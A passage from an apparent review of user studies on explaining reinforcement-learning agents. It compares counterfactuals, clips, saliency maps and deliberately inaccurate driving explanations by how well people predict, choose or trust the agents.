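| Predicted the agent's action | 70.94% | 76.19% |
| Chose the better agent for a stated goal | 58.62% | 53.17% |

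Prediction improved significantly (p = 0.0185), but only by about one more correct answer in 20. Participants did not get better at choosing an agent, and both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. They did rate RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so it can't show whether either method helped.

The agents in the user study were fully trained, but developers often have to explain agents that aren't. In a second game, Frozen Lake, RACCER found counterfactuals for 80.75% of cases with a fully trained agent, but only 43.5% with an agent given a tenth of the training. GANterfactual-RL always produced a picture, but its validity in Frozen Lake fell from 0.46 to 0.20 with the less trained agent.

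### Guessing what an agent wants to achieve

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's opinions about which explanations are clearest match how well they can use them to identify an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw a screen with an explanation of one agent's decision and picked that agent's goal from the four. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

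Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. One was a clip of the agent in a similar moment from its training. Another described, in words and a chart, the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two were a saliency map and a sentence stating the agent's next action.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Confident answers, out of 400 | Correct when confident | Rated understanding, 1–5 |
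|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip from training | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

The confidence columns combine "confident" and "very confident" answers. With the saliency map, people felt confident in nearly half of their answers but were right no more often than by guessing. Participants rated the sentence about the next action almost as helpful for understanding as the clip, although they identified far fewer goals with the sentence. The description of expected rewards came second for accuracy but last in the ratings.

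Towers and colleagues report that ratings of understanding and ease did not correlate with accuracy. Still, the clip came first in both ratings and accuracy, so a developer who chose the favourite would have chosen well. People were also more often right with the clip when they felt confident. But a developer could not have told from the ratings that people did little better than guessing with the sentence about the next action.

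Some of the correct answers in these averages were also easy to get. When shown expected rewards, people identified the goal of losing a life 50.5% of the time, because it was the only goal with negative rewards. They identified the other three goals about 30% of the time. When shown the sentence about the next action, people identified survival 46.5% of the time, because they favoured that answer, choosing it 144 times out of 400.

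The clip may have succeeded because it shows the agent playing, rather than because it explains the agent's decisions. The study had no group that watched ordinary footage of the same agent, so we can't tell how much the method's choice of clip added. Towers had also developed the two methods that performed best. His doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), concludes that people preferred these explanations of the agent's future. They did prefer the clips, but they gave the reward descriptions the lowest average on all three rating questions.

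Other research also suggests that people can be satisfied with explanations that teach them nothing. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal (2025)* compared useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which sound relevant but contain no usable information. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two, although the placebic ones did not improve test scores. In a task about Social Security benefits, Shymanski et al. found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test performance.

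### Why saliency maps suggested the wrong goals

For every one of the four goals, the most common answer with a saliency map was wrong:

| Actual goal | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat power pills and ghosts |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | Survive |
| Survive | Eat power pills and ghosts |
| Lose a life | Eat dots |

Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the features people consider important for a goal and those the network uses. An agent needs a ghost's position whether its goal is to hunt the ghost, escape it or be eaten by it, so the map looks the same in all three cases. A person who sees a bright ghost may still conclude that the agent is hunting it. People who share an assumption about what a hunter would look at will then make the same mistake, and more of them will agree on the wrong answer than if they had guessed.

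This is a good account of how a map can mislead, but the evidence for a consistent bias is weak. Even if everyone guessed at random, the most common answer would be wrong for all four goals about a third of the time (¾ × ¾ × ¾ × ¾ ≈ 0.32). The strongest evidence comes from the agent that tried to lose a life, where 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots" and no other answer got more than 25. Repeating the study with new screens would show whether people keep making the same errors.

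### When the car drives well and explains badly

The most obvious way to improve an explanation is to make it more accurate. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of accuracy by changing the explanations while keeping the driving the same. They showed 232 people videos from the CARLA simulator in which a car handled hazards such as pedestrians, flat tyres and drivers who ran red lights. Each person saw nine scenes, each with three different explanations.

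If the car was braking for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation gave both the action and the reason. A second version gave the right action but gave a cyclist as the reason. A third got both wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." The car drove correctly in every scene the researchers kept, and they dropped three others in which they later found small driving errors.

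| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car in this situation | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Comfort relying on it (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

All the differences between versions were highly significant. Even people's confidence in the car's driving fell by almost half, although the driving was identical, and it fell further when acting on the false description would have caused a crash. People also completed a broader questionnaire about trust in self-driving cars before and after the videos. It showed no general decline in trust, and the only significant change was that people felt they understood such cars' decisions less well.

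Kaufman and colleagues used comfort as a stand-in for trust, and asked people whether they would rely on the car but gave them no chance to do so. The errors probably stood out because everyone saw each scene three times with conflicting explanations. A passenger who hears one wrong explanation on an ordinary journey might not notice it. The study also had no version without an explanation, so it shows that errors reduce willingness to rely on a car, but not that accurate explanations increase it.

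The paper's averages don't support its advice that designers get the action right before the reason. A wrong reason alone lowered all four measures more than adding a wrong action did. Satisfaction, for instance, fell by 3.25 points with the wrong reason and by another 0.93 when the action was wrong too. Comparing the two kinds of error properly would require a version with only the action wrong, which the researchers left out as implausible.

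Whether people were right to lose confidence depends on how the explanations relate to the driving, as in the study of passengers who heard mistaken explanations. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators to help passengers judge the explanations and the driving, but acknowledge that these could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

"Accurate" here also meant only that an explanation matched what viewers could see, since the researchers wrote the explanations that way. An explanation can match the scene and the car's action without giving the reason the policy acted, as with ORION's braking text, and viewers would see no error to object to. The study therefore shows that people object to obvious mistakes, but gives no reason to think they would favor faithful explanations.

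### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge an explanation by its "actionability", meaning its ability to affect or change what people do. They propose these measures:

| Use | What researchers measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predicting the agent's next actions | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term plans |
| Debugging | Picking the agent's overall goal from a list | Needs several agents trained with different rewards |
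| Debugging | Predicting its next sub-goal | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Debugging | Naming a change that would alter its action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Teaming | How well people and agents complete a task | They may do well without the explanation |
| Teaming | How often they get in each other's way | Hard to measure |
| Both | Time taken | Very noisy |

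Unlike satisfaction ratings, these tests have correct answers or observable results. That matters because a false explanation can also change behaviour, so a change in behaviour alone isn't a success. Gyevnar and Towers still recommend asking for opinions, mainly to check whether confidence matches performance. They also recommend a baseline without an explanation, which could be a plain statement of the agent's next action. The goal study included that statement as one of its four conditions, and the saliency map did no better.

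None of the debugging measures requires people to find or repair a fault. The teaming measures could include both timely and needless takeovers by a supervisor as part of task performance, but researchers would have to build a task in which the agent sometimes fails.

### Which outcomes changed

The studies in this table used different agents, questions and scoring, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that the same explanation can improve one outcome and leave another unchanged.

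| Study | What differed in the explanation | Outcome | Did it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues, Space Invaders | Generated counterfactuals instead of similar real screens | Picking the faulty agent | Yes, 90% against 47% |
| Huber and colleagues, Pac-Man | New counterfactuals instead of none | Identifying what matters to the agent | Yes, 1.65 against 0.8 out of 3 |
| Huber and colleagues, Pac-Man | New counterfactuals instead of none | Choosing the right agent | No significant improvement |
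| Gajcin and Dusparic, grid world | Reachable counterfactuals instead of image-based ones | Predicting actions | Slightly, 76% against 71% |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, grid world | Reachable counterfactuals instead of image-based ones | Choosing the right agent | No significant improvement |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, highway crashes (ACTER) | Added the actions that would have avoided the crash | Correcting new crashes | No, 17% against 18.5% |
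| Huber, Weitz and colleagues, Pac-Man | Important clips instead of random ones, both without saliency maps | Choosing the better agent | Yes, 70% against 54% |
| Huber, Weitz and colleagues, Pac-Man | Added saliency maps to important clips | Choosing the better agent | No, 71% against 70% |
| Amitai and colleagues, highway | Reward bars and alternative outcomes together, instead of bars alone | Identifying the agent's priorities | Yes, 64% against 45% |
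| Towers and colleagues, Ms. Pac-Man | Clips from training instead of the next action in words | Identifying the agent's goal | Yes, 53.0% against 28.7% |
| Towers and colleagues, Ms. Pac-Man | Saliency maps instead of the next action in words | Identifying the agent's goal | No improvement, 22.5% against 28.7% |
| Kaufman and colleagues, simulated driving | Wrong action and reason instead of an accurate explanation | Stated willingness to rely on the car | Yes, down from 36.5% to 16.0% |
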